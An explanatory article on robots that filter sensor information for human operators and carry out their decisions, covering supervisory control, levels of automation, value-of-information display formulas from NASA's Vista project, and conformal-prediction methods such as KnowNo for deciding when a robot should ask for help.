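# Robots that filter information for human operators and act on their decisions

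## How the work is divided between robot and operator

Robots that search buildings, patrol ground or drive on public roads collect far more data than a person can review. In one family of designs, a person makes the decisions and the robot does nearly everything else. Software on the robot selects a small part of the data and shows it to the person with a question, and the robot then carries out the person's answer. Engineers have proposed or built such systems for disaster response, security patrols, driverless taxis and weapons.

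*An Event-based Communication Concept for Human Supervision of Autonomous Robot Teams* (Petersen and von Stryk, 2011) describes a ground robot from the Technical University of Darmstadt that explores a partly collapsed building on its own, maps it with a laser scanner, and looks for trapped people with a daylight camera and a thermal camera. When something in the rubble is about as warm as a human body, the software checks the thermal reading against the other sensors. If the reading still looks like a person, the robot sends the operator a message with the camera images and a map of the spot. The operator can confirm the victim, discard the victim, or have the robot try to collect more information. In a real collapse, confirming the victim would send rescuers to that spot.

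The operator is the person who receives this message and answers it. Petersen and von Stryk call this person the "supervisor" and keep "operator" for someone who drives a single robot. The filter is the part of the software that selects, ranks or summarises what the operator sees. Here it reduces a long stream of sensor readings to a few pictures and a question. The answer is a delegated decision, because the operator makes it and the robot carries it out. This arrangement is a form of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and steps in at intervals while the machine runs the task.

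This arrangement differs from teleoperation and remote assistance. In teleoperation, a person drives or steers the robot directly from a distance, usually with hand controls and a video screen. In remote assistance, a term familiar from driverless taxis, a person gives information or advice from a distance to a machine that keeps control of its own movement.

How well the operator answers depends on situation awareness, a concept that the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley developed for pilots. It has three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. For example, an operator might notice a warm patch on the thermal image, recognise it as a person under a slab, and then expect the slab to shift.

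### Four stages, and who does each

The usual terms for dividing such work come from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They split any task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. They also warn that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, a person who answers the search robot's queries judges a series of candidates found by somebody else's software instead of searching the building.

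The Darmstadt robot gathers and analyses the readings, the operator makes the selection, and the robot then acts on it. Other systems divide the work differently.

| Arrangement | Gathers information | Analyses it | Selects a decision | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Robot's sensors, which the operator aims | Operator | Operator | Operator, through the controls |
| System that recommends an action | Machine | Machine | Machine proposes, person chooses | Often the person |
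| Robot that filters and asks | Robot | Robot | Operator | Robot |
| Robot that acts unless vetoed | Robot | Robot | Robot, unless the operator objects | Robot |

Real systems move between these rows, sometimes within one mission. Petersen and von Stryk let their robots put a decision to the operator in three ways. With a veto query, the robot chooses a course of action and starts on it after a set time, and the operator has a set time in which to object. The designer sets the two times independently, so the robot can start before the operator's time to object runs out. With a confirmation query, the robot chooses a course, shows the alternatives beside it, and waits for the operator to respond. In the third form, the robot lists the possible courses without choosing one and waits for the operator to pick.

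An operator is "in the loop" when the robot cannot act until the operator answers, and "on the loop" when the robot acts by itself while the operator watches and can stop it. Confirmation queries and open choices put the operator in the loop, while veto queries put the operator on the loop.

Petersen and von Stryk remark that a confirmation query and an open choice are the same for the robot, since it waits for an answer in both cases. They see a psychological difference for the human, who finds a selection already made when asked to confirm. They do not test this difference, but it matters because a confirmation query carries a recommendation. The operator formally has the same power in both cases, but a robot that sends a confirmation query has already taken on part of the stage that the design was supposed to leave to a person.

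The veto also has a weakness. Petersen and von Stryk suggest that if unanswered queries pile up, the system should hold back the veto queries, because they would probably expire before the operator noticed them. This is a sensible way to manage workload, but it presumably also means that the robot goes ahead on its own choice during the busiest minutes, when the operator is only nominally on the loop.

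### What the operator hands over

A delegated decision can be narrow or very wide. The narrowest kind is a yes or no to one proposed action, but even that can authorise more than the operator expects. *Robot as Partner*, by Fong, Thorpe and Baur, gives the example of a patrol robot that detects motion, shows the operator an image, and asks whether the figure is an intruder. If the operator says yes, the robot will follow the intruder, so an answer about an image also authorises a pursuit of no stated length.

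A menu gives the operator more choice, but only among the options it lists. The victim query is a menu with three options. The option to collect more information is probably the most valuable, because it lets an operator who distrusts the pictures ask for better ones instead of having to accept or reject the robot's evidence as it stands.

Standing instructions have the widest effect, because the operator gives them before knowing which cases they will cover. In the Darmstadt design, these instructions are policies that set whether the robots send a given type of message. An operator who trusts the robots can switch off routine progress reports and keep only the warning that a robot has stopped making progress. Policies also control messages about possible victims. Petersen and von Stryk contrast an operator with little trust in the automatic detection, who may want a message for every human-like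 temperature, with a more trusting one who is content to hear only about candidates the robots have verified. Both operators confirm or discard the candidates they receive, but the second has also agreed in advance not to see a large class of warm shapes.

Such an instruction controls what the robot reports, and therefore which decisions the operator gets to make. The design includes a partial safeguard, a warning that a victim candidate has been discarded and why, but a policy can suppress that warning too.

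### From levels of automation to situation overview

The idea of grading the division of labour goes back to undersea work, where murky water, depth and cost made machines an attractive alternative to divers. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers might share control of remote vehicles and their manipulators and sensors. It is best known for its scale of ten levels of automation. In the wording that later papers usually quote, the computer offers no help at level 1. At levels 2 to 4, it lists all the options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person objects in time. At level 7 it acts and always reports afterwards, at level 8 it reports only on request, and at level 9 it reports only if it judges a report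 worthwhile. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

The scale has remained in use, and it distinguishes precisely between approval and veto. It is less good at showing how much a robot filters information. A robot whose operator picks freely from a list scores low, even if software chose all the evidence the operator saw. The four-stage model improved on the scale by treating the gathering and analysis of information as separate stages.

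By the early 1990s, engineers were deliberately designing systems to select evidence for the operator. *Tele-Assistance for Semi-Autonomous Robots* (Rogers and Murphy, 1993) describes a system that combined two programs. One ran on a mobile robot and tried to diagnose the robot's sensing failures. The other ran on the operator's side and took over when that diagnosis failed. It requested particular images from the robot, enhanced them, listed possible explanations, and pointed the operator to the parts worth looking at.

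In one of their scenarios, a robot acting as a security guard had to tell whether a desk area had changed since its last visit, and the researchers covered its camera lens with opaque plastic. The robot judged its evidence too weak and added a colour camera, then found that the two cameras disagreed. It ran diagnostics, which found no hardware fault, and then called for help. The assistant program would then display both images at once so that the operator could spot the covered lens.

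A second scenario involved an infrared image of a drill press. When the software divided the temperature range into six equal colour bands, the picture was almost entirely yellow because the press was so hot, and an operator could not have used it. A colour scheme based on the program's information about drill presses produced a usable picture from the same data, with the heat profile visible.

Rogers and Murphy write that the system presents and enhances information to "influence the direction of the operator's problem-solving". They meant this influence to help the operator, and it clearly does when a lens is covered. Their evidence is thin, however, because they built the scenarios from recorded sensor data, called some of the results "somewhat artificial", and were still preparing live trials with an operator in Atlanta and a robot in Colorado.

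In collaborative control, which Fong, Thorpe and Baur developed around the turn of the century, the operator helps the robot, whereas teleassistance gives the operator the kind of help an expert would. The robot asks the operator questions when its own perception or reasoning falls short. For example, its range sensors might give conflicting readings about whether something blocks the path. The robot could wait, detour or drive on, but any of these may turn out badly. If it sends the operator a camera image instead, the operator may see at a glance that it can safely drive on.

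An operator can attend to only one request at a time, so the system ranks its questions by attributes such as priority, expiry time and required expertise. The robot keeps some control over decisions. If nobody answers, it may raise its own level of autonomy. It also has a model of the operator's expertise and accuracy, so it can weigh an answer against other factors instead of simply accepting it. Some answers are therefore decisions delegated to the operator, while others are closer to advice.

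Fong and colleagues tested the system in an interview-based study in which users explored a cluttered space with the robot's help. Novices said that the dialogue helped them understand the robot's problems. Experts were less satisfied, mainly because they grew tired of answering, but they also said that the questions kept them engaged. Different users could answer the same question quite differently, and questions without enough detail were hard to answer. This type of study cannot show how often the answers were right, but it established early that each question places a burden on the person who must answer it.

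Petersen and von Stryk then asked what a person needs to know to supervise a whole team. Situation awareness in the pilot's sense takes the viewpoint of a single vehicle and usually depends on continuous video or live maps. Nobody can maintain it for many robots at once, so Petersen and von Stryk proposed a coarser kind of knowledge, "situation overview", with two parts. Robot overview covers each machine's location, health, current task and plans. Mission overview covers the team's progress and how well its members coordinate. Both are necessary. In their example of an office building, if every robot explores the same room in the same way, each one performs well but the team performs badly.

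The robots send discrete messages about events instead of a constant video stream, and include pictures when the operator needs them for a decision. They send a map when, for example, a robot has travelled another three metres or entered a room. The authors acknowledge that too few messages can leave the operator without an overview, while too many can cause stress. An operator who receives many messages about mostly trivial decisions may also become complacent and overlook a wrong one. They advise inexperienced operators to begin with no restrictions on messages and add them gradually, which lets operators learn what information each restriction will remove.

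A later interface from the same laboratory, described in *Hector UI* (Fabian and von Stryk, 2023), restored some of the video. It shows two live camera views, each with its frame rate and delay, beside a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. In supervisory mode the robot runs its mission and may ask the operator to confirm a possible victim, as its predecessor did, but the operator can look around freely in the meantime. This lets the operator check the filter if the link can carry the video and the operator has attention to spare.

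### Why engineers build it this way, and what it leaves open

Fabian and von Stryk point out that rescuers often cannot safely enter a building until firefighters have the fire under control or engineers have reinforced the structure, which can take hours that trapped people may not have. A robot can go in immediately, but driving it by hand is often impractical because radio links in such places are weak and transmission delay makes fine control difficult or impossible. Ordinary teleoperation is also tiring and takes one operator per robot. One person can look after several robots if each requests input only when it needs a decision.

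The case for keeping a human operator rests mainly on judgement. Petersen and von Stryk relied on a 1951 comparison that rated people above machines in perception, reasoning and flexibility, and they expected this advantage to last for the near future. Machine vision has since improved so much that their argument about interpreting images looks weaker than it did in 2011. Their point about experience and implicit knowledge, which engineers cannot easily write into a robot's model of the world, has held up better. For some decisions, people also want a person to answer for the result, regardless of skill.

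All of these reasons assume that the operator really decides. But the robot is designed to withhold most of what it finds, and the withheld information could have changed the operator's decision. Suppose two operators have identical robots in the same rubble, except that one robot reports every warm reading and the other reports only those that pass its own check. If a slab hides most of a victim's body heat, the reading fails the second robot's check and the robot sends no message. Its operator can answer every question correctly and still never get the chance to decide about that victim. Both operators have the formal right to decide, but whoever set the filter may hold part of the real authority, meaning effective control over the outcome.

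Engineers' categories show how hard it is to separate informing an operator from influencing the operator's decision. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 written requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers into six broad groups. One group covers information sharing, which makes the state of the system visible without prescribing any action. Another covers decision support, which actively shapes what the human chooses, including by volunteering data that directs a response. A third covers control and coordination. The scheme could classify 412 of 448 new requirements, so the distinction is workable for people who write specifications.

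Filtering does not fit neatly into the taxonomy. The victim query belongs under decision support by the taxonomy's definitions, although it appears to just share information, because the robot sends the picture and asks the operator for an answer. The policy that suppressed a hundred weaker readings fits the control group because the operator set it, but it also influenced the operator's choice, and the operator may have forgotten that it exists.

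Design papers describe what a system can do but seldom measure what operators do with it, so they cannot settle how much the division of work matters in practice. Theory can prove, from stated assumptions, which information is worth showing, or that a filter with certain aims could steer a rational person, but it cannot show how often either happens. Laboratory experiments can vary the filter while holding the task constant, so they can show that it causes errors such as automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's cue unchecked or to miss what it did not flag. However, their participants are often students, and no lives depend on their decisions. Rescue trials include dust, bad radio links and professional responders, but usually have few runs and no comparison group. Driverless taxis and weapons have real consequences on a larger scale, but companies and armed forces control most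 of the records. The demand for meaningful human control also has practical force in these cases. It requires that a machine's actions respond to human reasons and can be traced to a person who understands them.

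## Theory: calculating what to show and when to ask

A robot that filters information has to decide which findings to show the operator and when to ask a question. Researchers usually approach the first choice using the value of information, which is how much a decision is expected to improve if the person making it learns something first. To decide when to ask, much recent work uses prediction sets, which are lists of options built to contain the right one with at least a chosen probability.

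For an ideal reasoner who reads instantly, free information never makes decisions worse on average. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a short proof for yes-or-no questions. Plotted against the probability of "yes", each action's expected payoff is a straight line. An ideal reasoner takes the action with the highest expected payoff at the current probability, so the reasoner's expected payoff follows the upper edge of these lines, which can only bend upwards. New information raises the probability in some cases and lowers it in others, but leaves its average unchanged. Because the curve bends upwards, the average payoff with the information is at least as high as the payoff without it.

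Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research and Matthew Barry of NASA's Johnson Space Center studied how to choose what to show engineers who watch crowded screens in an emergency. In *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (1995), they point out that reading takes time and that large amounts of data cause confusion, though they accept that extra information would never hurt if it took no time or effort to absorb. They cite psychological experiments in which people could consider only five to nine items at once, or about two in a setting full of distractions. A display should therefore include an item only if its value outweighs the harm from the delay it causes.

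### What one reading is worth

Suppose a search robot finds a shape in the rubble that has a 0.3 probability of being a victim. Missing a victim is a loss of 100 units, and dispatching rescuers needlessly is a loss of 20. If the operator knows nothing more, dispatching has an expected loss of 0.7 × 20 = 14 and leaving the shape alone has an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30, so the operator dispatches rescuers.

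The robot also has a thermal sensor that detects 90% of victims and gives a false alarm on 10% of other shapes. An operator who follows the sensor misses a victim in 3% of all cases and sends a team needlessly in 7%. The expected loss is then 3 + 1.4 = 4.4, so the reading is worth 14 − 4.4 = 9.6.

If the operator needs 20 seconds to read the information and each second of delay causes a loss of 0.3, the total loss is 6 and the robot should show it. If conditions are worse and each second causes a loss of 0.6, the total is 12 and the robot should leave it out. The break-even point is a loss of 0.48 per second. The sensor is equally accurate in both cases, so the right filter depends on urgency as well as data quality.

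An informative reading is worth nothing if it cannot change the choice. Gans's general rule is to act when the probability exceeds the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a miss. Here that threshold is 20/120, or one in six. Suppose a cheaper sensor detects 60% of victims and gives false alarms on 40% of other shapes. When it finds nothing, the probability of a victim falls from 0.30 to 0.22, which is still above one in six. The operator should therefore dispatch regardless of the reading, so any time spent looking at it is wasted.

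### The formulas for a display

The 9.6 figure is an average over results that nobody has seen yet. It suits a designer choosing what to put on the screen, or a robot that would have to drive closer to take the reading. Often, though, the robot already has the result but the operator doesn't. Horvitz and Barry define a separate quantity for this situation, the expected value of revealed information (EVRI).

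Let *E* be the evidence that the operator already sees and *e* an extra item. *A*(*E*) is the action that looks best to someone who has seen only *E*. The term eu[*A*] is the expected utility of that action, calculated from all the evidence the machine holds. Then:

EVRI(*e*) = eu[*A*(*E* + *e*)] − eu[*A*(*E*)]

If the 90% sensor raises an alarm, the EVRI is zero because the operator would dispatch even without seeing the result. If the sensor finds nothing, the probability of a victim drops to about 0.045. Leaving the shape alone then has an expected loss of 4.5, against 19.1 for dispatching, so the EVRI is about 14.5. The sensor finds nothing in 66% of cases, and 66% of 14.5 gives the earlier average of 9.6.

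A robot that knows the result can therefore do better than a fixed rule. Even when a second of the operator's time is valued at 0.6, the robot should show the negative result, because 14.5 exceeds 12, and it should never spend the operator's time on an alarm. As a side effect, every thermal reading the operator sees is evidence against sending a team. Each message is worth the operator's time, but an operator who does not know the rule could easily conclude that the sensor hardly ever finds anyone.

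The net version, NEVRI, includes the reading time *t* in the calculation:

NEVRI(*e*) = eu[*A*(*E* + *e*), *t*(*E* + *e*)] − eu[*A*(*E*), *t*(*E*)]

The example uses the simplest case, which subtracts a fixed penalty for each second of delay. The formula also allows for delays that change which action is best, as when a patient must reach a hospital before a certain time.

EVRI and NEVRI assume an operator who would act exactly as the machine's best model recommends. A novice may not. Horvitz and Barry therefore define the expected value of displayed information, or EVDI, which replaces the best action with the probability *p* that the operator will take each possible action *Aᵢ*:

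EVDI(*e*) = Σ *p*(*Aᵢ* | *E* + *e*) · eu[*Aᵢ*, *t*(*E* + *e*)] − Σ *p*(*Aᵢ* | *E*) · eu[*Aᵢ*, *t*(*E*)]

Suppose the operator distrusts the thermal sensor and holds the team back only half the time when it finds nothing. The negative result is then worth about 7.3 instead of 14.5. That is less than the 12 the formula deducts for reading it at the higher rate, so the robot should hide it. A sceptical operator thus sees less of the sensor's output and has fewer chances to learn that the sensor is reliable. The formula includes only the result's value for the current decision and leaves out what the operator might learn for later ones.

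### The Space Shuttle displays

Horvitz and Barry developed these measures in the Vista project, which began in 1991 and built software for the flight engineers who watched the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems from Mission Control in Houston. If something went wrong during a critical engine burn, an engineer had to decide whether to continue the burn, halt it, or redirect fuel to other engines. Continuing could destroy the engine or the Shuttle, but halting too early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean or miss a chance to re-enter the atmosphere. The engineer had to make this decision while looking at a screen full of pressures, temperatures and voltages, some of them from faulty sensors.

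The project team built a probabilistic model of the engines that covered both sensor and engine failures. Vista-II went into service in 1993. When the probability of a fault passed a small threshold, the system listed possible faults in order of likelihood and possible actions in order of expected utility. The display enlarged the panel for a troubled subsystem but kept every panel in its usual place, so engineers did not have to search for it. They could still call up any other data by hand.

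That manual access limits the harm from a bad choice by the filter, as long as the engineer has time to use it. Horvitz and Barry also propose a milder use of their measures, in which the software keeps all the data on the screen and colours the most valuable items. They had built this into a prototype of the next version, Vista-III, and expected NASA to certify it within a year. In a riskier proposal, the software would search for the smallest set of evidence that still supports the action it considers best. The engineer could read such a display quickly, but would see little that could expose a mistake in the software's judgement.

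Engineers built such displays in the Vista work, and NASA put a related system into service. The work did not measure whether decisions improved. Horvitz and Barry report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic, which is encouraging but weak evidence. They also acknowledge that checking every combination of data is usually impractical, so real systems would have to value items one at a time or in prepared groups. Valuing items one at a time can underrate two readings that matter only together.

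Another application they mention is choosing what to send to a distant decision-maker over a link with limited capacity. A robot in a collapsed building has to make this choice, because each picture it sends uses scarce radio capacity as well as the operator's time.

### What the operator already has

These calculations measure how much a signal is worth to someone who uses it well. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines value the same way and warns that real performance can be lower, because people may misread a recommendation or give it too much or too little weight. A signal is also worth less to someone who already has the same information.

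Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, offer a way to measure what a signal would add. Let *R*(*V*) be the expected payoff of an ideal reasoner who sees the signals *V*, and let *D* be the decisions a person has already made without the new signal. The extra value of *V* is:

*R*(*D* and *V*) − *R*(*D*)

The idea is that any information a person uses will leave a trace in their decisions. A signal adds little if the decisions already vary with the truth in the way the signal does, but a large difference means the person is missing something useful. A rescue service could apply this to a log of possible victims that its operators confirmed or discarded, and find out which sensor the operators neglect. It would also need to know whether the discarded shapes were victims, which may be hard to find out after a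 real collapse.

Guo and colleagues tested the measure with 421 people recruited online, who each estimated the prices of 12 houses and then revised their estimates after seeing a computer model's prediction. The two models tested were about equally accurate, with average errors of around 14%, but one had more to add to human judgement because it also used two features that the researchers had disguised so people could not interpret them. That model reduced people's errors by 6.24 percentage points, against 5.96 for the other, a small difference in the predicted direction. When the researchers also highlighted the features where the more useful model had most to add, the reduction rose to 6.94 points, about one point more than with no explanation.

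The experiment supports the idea that a filter should prioritise information the operator lacks over information that is most accurate in general. The test was favourable, though, because the researchers created the gap in people's knowledge themselves, and the house-price task involved no time pressure.

Their analysis of fake videos better shows how much information people leave unused. Using judgements that other researchers had collected from 5,524 people, they estimated how much of the available information each set of decisions captured. People alone captured about 15% of the possible value, and a computer model's predictions captured about 65%. People who could see the model's predictions captured only about 30%, less than half of what the predictions captured alone. A calculation that assumed people would make ideal use of the predictions would have greatly overestimated the benefit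 of showing them.

### When information changes how much people check

An operator who receives a cue can often check further before acting, by asking for another picture or sending the robot to look from the other side. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study this sequence mathematically in *Does AI Help or Harm?*. In their model, a person receives advice, chooses how much effort to spend checking, and then acts. The researchers judge the quality of the final action separately from this effort, since the person often bears it privately and others cannot easily observe it.

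When there are only two possible states of the world, advice provably never lowers average decision quality, for any set of actions and payoffs and for a broad family of checking costs. With three or more states, it can. In one example, a treatment greatly helps patients with severe disease, slightly helps low-risk patients and harms a third group. Someone who starts out unsure will gather diagnostic information despite its cost. Advice can make that person confident enough to stop checking, even though the checks would have improved the treatment decision. With four or more states, advice can also draw attention away from the distinctions that matter most. Making the advice more informative does not reliably solve these problems, because decision quality can fall before it rises as the advice improves.

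The reassuring result for two states depends on how the cost of checking is modeled. Chen and colleagues assume that a person can gather any amount of information, at a cost that depends on how much uncertainty it removes. A robot's second look at a shape probably costs the same however sure the operator already is. Suppose a close inspection reveals with certainty whether the shape is a victim and costs 10 units. Without the thermal reading, the expected loss from deciding without an inspection is 14, so the operator inspects and never misses a victim. With the reading, that expected loss is between 4 and 5 whatever the reading shows, so the operator skips the inspection. The average loss from wrong decisions rises from 0 to 4.4, and the operator misses a victim in 3% of cases.

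The operator is still acting sensibly, because the total loss falls from 10 to 4.4. If the 10 units are time that other trapped people need, this is a good trade. If they are mainly the operator's own effort, the rescue service would probably prefer the inspection. A filter designer therefore has to decide whose losses count.

Limited attention also affects the form a robot's reports should take. Gans compares software that reports a probability and leaves the user to weigh the costs with software whose developers have built the costs into its training. In principle, both can lead to the same choices. In practice, training with built-in costs can give different cases nearly the same score, and no later rule can then separate them. He proves that, under certain conditions, reporting the probability is at least as good for every set of costs. He also shows that these conditions do not always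 hold for common ways of weighting errors, so developers need to check them.

That result assumes a user who can easily turn a probability into the right action. When this takes real mental effort, Gans finds that a compressed output with the costs already built in can be better. An operator with only seconds to decide may find "send a team" more useful than "probability 0.79". But the compressed output also moves part of the decision to whoever set the costs, and an operator who would weigh them differently may have no way to tell that the output reflects different weights.

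### When the robot should ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), from Princeton University and Google DeepMind, introduced KnowNo, the most influential recent method for deciding when to ask. It is for robots that take spoken or written instructions and plan with a large language model, a program trained to predict text. Such programs can give wrong answers with high confidence, and instructions are often ambiguous. If someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, one of them metal, the robot should ask which one.

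KnowNo gives the language model the instruction and a text description of the scene. The model proposes four different next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the software reads the probability the model assigns to each answer letter. KnowNo uses these probabilities as scores but does not assume they are accurate.

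To correct for this, KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from past cases with known answers. The robot keeps every option that scores at or above the threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it shows the remaining options to a person and asks them to choose.

In a simplified case with four options and a target of 85%, an engineer collects 99 past cases, notes the score the model gave the right option in each, and ranks the scores from highest to lowest. The threshold is the 85th score, say 0.20. If a new case comes from the same source, the score of its right option is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible places in the ranking. It therefore has at least an 85% chance of reaching the threshold, however good or bad the language model is.

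An operator tells a robot in a corridor to "check the room on the left", and the robot finds two doors on that side. It scores "enter the near door" at 0.48, "enter the far door" at 0.33, "wait for the dust to settle" at 0.12 and "turn back" at 0.07. Two options reach the threshold of 0.20, so the robot asks which door the operator means. If the near door had scored 0.86, no other option could have reached the threshold and the robot would have gone in. A stricter target of 95% uses the 95th score in the ranking, which might be 0.10. The robot would then also offer to wait, and would ask more often in general.

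Ren and colleagues calibrated with 400 cases and adjusted the threshold so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn. Labelling the cases took them 1.5 to 4 hours. That is little work for tabletop tasks, but a rescue service would struggle to find 400 comparable scenes from collapsed buildings.

"Robots That Ask For Help" compared KnowNo on real robots with a robot that never asks and with a simpler method that adds options, highest score first, until their scores sum to a set level. In one trial, a mobile robot picked up and sorted objects in an office kitchen. In another, a robot arm sorted toy food according to preferences that the instructions only partly revealed.

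| Trial | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Office kitchen | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Office kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Sorting toy food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting toy food | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting toy food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |

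KnowNo met its targets for a right plan, which were 85% in the kitchen and 75% with the toy food. Asking for help raised success in the kitchen from 51% to 76%. KnowNo was about as successful as the simpler method and asked fewer questions. But it still needed help in two-thirds of the kitchen trials, which is a heavy load for an operator looking after several robots. The researchers had deliberately included many ambiguous instructions, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower.

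The gap between 87% and 76% in the kitchen arose because the robot sometimes could not physically carry out the plan. KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes that the robot can carry it out.

### Why a robot asks too often

KnowNo compensates for a poor language model by asking for help more often. Ren and colleagues ran the kitchen scenarios, without the robot, using GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that tended to favour options D and E whatever they contained. The system still met its 85% target, but it asked for help in 86% of cases. In the corridor example, if the model had often given low scores to right answers, the threshold would fall to perhaps 0.05. All four options would then pass, and the operator would have to choose from the full list.

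*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, addresses this problem and also drops the assumption that the robot can do whatever the operator picks. The robot generates ten possible courses of movement and predicts the result of each with a learned simulator. A vision-language model describes these results in words and scores the descriptions against the instruction, along with a "none of the above" option. The robot acts if the prediction set contains a single course of movement and asks a question if it contains several options. If the set contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take over the controls and correct its movement, and it learns from the correction.

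They trace over-asking to overconfident scores. Suppose the instruction is to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side", and all ten courses of movement end at the right-hand hole. When asked directly, the model scores the right-hand hole very highly and doesn't account for the possibility that the user is left-handed. When such cases turn up during calibration, the correct answer has a very low score, so the threshold has to drop to include it. The robot then asks needless questions in clear cases.

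Their remedy is to split up the model's reasoning before calibration. The model lists what the user might mean and gives each meaning a probability. It then scores every option under each meaning, and the software adds up the weighted results:

P(option) = Σ P(option | meaning) × P(meaning)

This gives "none of the above" a reasonable score when the user may be left-handed. In tests with a target of 85%, the approach gave the best balance between including the right options and avoiding needless questions. Telling the model to reason step by step did not achieve this balance, because it then classified almost everything as ambiguous and often triggered a question in nearly every case.

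In a task where a robot arm had to place a cup in one of two bins, an earlier system without calibration completed 50% of the ambiguous instructions and took a wrong action on 40%. When the robot asked calibrated questions, it completed 65% and took a wrong action on 10%. After it also learned from human corrections, it completed 80%, but wrong actions rose to 20%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so a difference of ten percentage points is two trials.

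Yuan and colleagues also report that their robot needed less human intervention than two established methods of learning from corrections. In the cup task, people intervened in 6% of the steps, compared with 10% and 16% for the other methods. They counted a question as a single step because answering is easier than steering an arm. This is fair for physical effort, but it may understate the burden on an operator who has to interrupt another task to read the question.

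When several options would be acceptable, KnowNo aims to include at least one of them in its prediction set, while Yuan and colleagues aim to include all of them so that the robot does not choose for an operator who has not stated a preference. This produces longer lists and some extra questions, but it leaves more of the choice with the operator.

### How far the guarantee reaches

A guarantee of 85% is an average over cases like those in the calibration set, so the rate can be lower for some kinds of case. If four-fifths of cases are easy and the prediction set contains the right option in 95% of them, it can miss the right option in more than half of the hard cases and still reach 85% overall (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 45% = 85%). In a search, the hard cases could be the people under slabs whom the robot is there to find. If the next building differs from the calibration scenes, the guarantee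 no longer applies, and the method does not warn the operator.

Conformal prediction also treats a set that leaves out the right option as one failure, whether the robot then wastes a minute or drives into a wall. Value-of-information calculations take the consequences into account. In the corridor, suppose the near door scores 0.86 and "turn back" scores 0.02, but entering when turning back is right would mean a loss of 1,000 units. The expected loss from that possibility is 20 units. If asking a question means a loss of 5 units, the robot should ask, but under KnowNo's rule it would enter. However, conformal prediction works with unreliable scores, whereas the expected loss of 20 is meaningful only if 0.02 is close to the true probability.

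In long tasks, accurate confidence at every step does not give accurate confidence about the whole task, because errors at different steps are connected. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show this in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of research on language models that carry out tasks in many steps, mostly in software. For example, if a robot gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, it could complete the whole task in anywhere from 50% of runs, if every error falls in a different run, to 95%, if the errors all fall in the same runs. In the paper's own experiments, the models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

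KnowNo deals with this by calibrating on whole tasks. For each past task, it takes the lowest score that the right option received at any step. It then ranks these scores to set a threshold that covers every step together. This lowers the threshold and leads to more questions, which may partly explain why the food-sorting robot asked for help in 92% of trials.

The guarantee also assumes that the operator answers correctly. Ren and colleagues state this assumption and also made it in their experiments. Suppose the prediction set misses the right option in at most 15% of cases, the robot asks in 40% of cases, and the operator answers 5% of the questions wrongly. The wrong answers can cause failures in another 0.4 × 5% = 2% of all cases, so the guaranteed success rate falls from 85% to 83%. If the operator is wrong 20% of the time, it falls to 77%.

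Asking more questions also gives the operator more chances to make a mistake. If a robot asks in 80% of cases and its operator is wrong 5% of the time, it loses 4 points to operator error, twice as many as before. The error rate may also rise as the operator tires of answering, as the experts in Fong and colleagues' study did. A very cautious setting can therefore cancel some of the safety it was meant to add.

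KnowNo also expects the operator to notice when the right option is missing from the list and stop the robot. If the operator picks the most plausible item instead, the robot takes a wrong action when it could have stopped safely. Both outcomes count as failures under KnowNo's guarantee, because the list omitted the right option. The fifth option, "an option not listed here", lets the operator reject the other items, but it appears only when it scores high enough.

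Finally, the calculation depends on what the robot has perceived. Ren and colleagues assume that the text description covers everything relevant in the scene, and Yuan and colleagues assume that the simulator's predictions and the descriptions of them are correct. If the robot has not detected a person behind the far door, no option will mention that person, however well the operator answers.

### Whose values and whose knowledge

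Both methods need a model of what the operator values and knows. In the thermal example, the reading is worth 9.6 if missing a victim counts as a loss of 100 units. If the loss is more than 420, the operator should send a team even when the sensor finds nothing, so the reading is worth zero. A robot that assumes a loss of 1,000 would therefore never show the reading. An operator who would have put the loss at 100 would not get a useful reading and would have no sign that it exists.

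A mistake about what the operator knows has similar effects. Suppose a search team has told the operator by radio that the room is almost certainly empty, which lowers the probability of a victim to 0.02. Even an alarm from the thermal sensor raises it only to about 0.16, just under the one-in-six threshold. A robot that has not received the radio message will interrupt the operator with a reading that cannot change the decision.

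Horvitz and Barry tried to build the missing model of the user. They asked trainers of flight engineers to remove from the full engine model the distinctions that a trainee would not know. The trainers found this manageable, and tests indicated that the reduced models behaved like users at some level of training. Predicting what trainees would do was harder, because people do not always combine their beliefs and preferences consistently. Horvitz and Barry therefore considered EVDI more promising for training and preferred EVRI for live missions, where only experts made the decisions.

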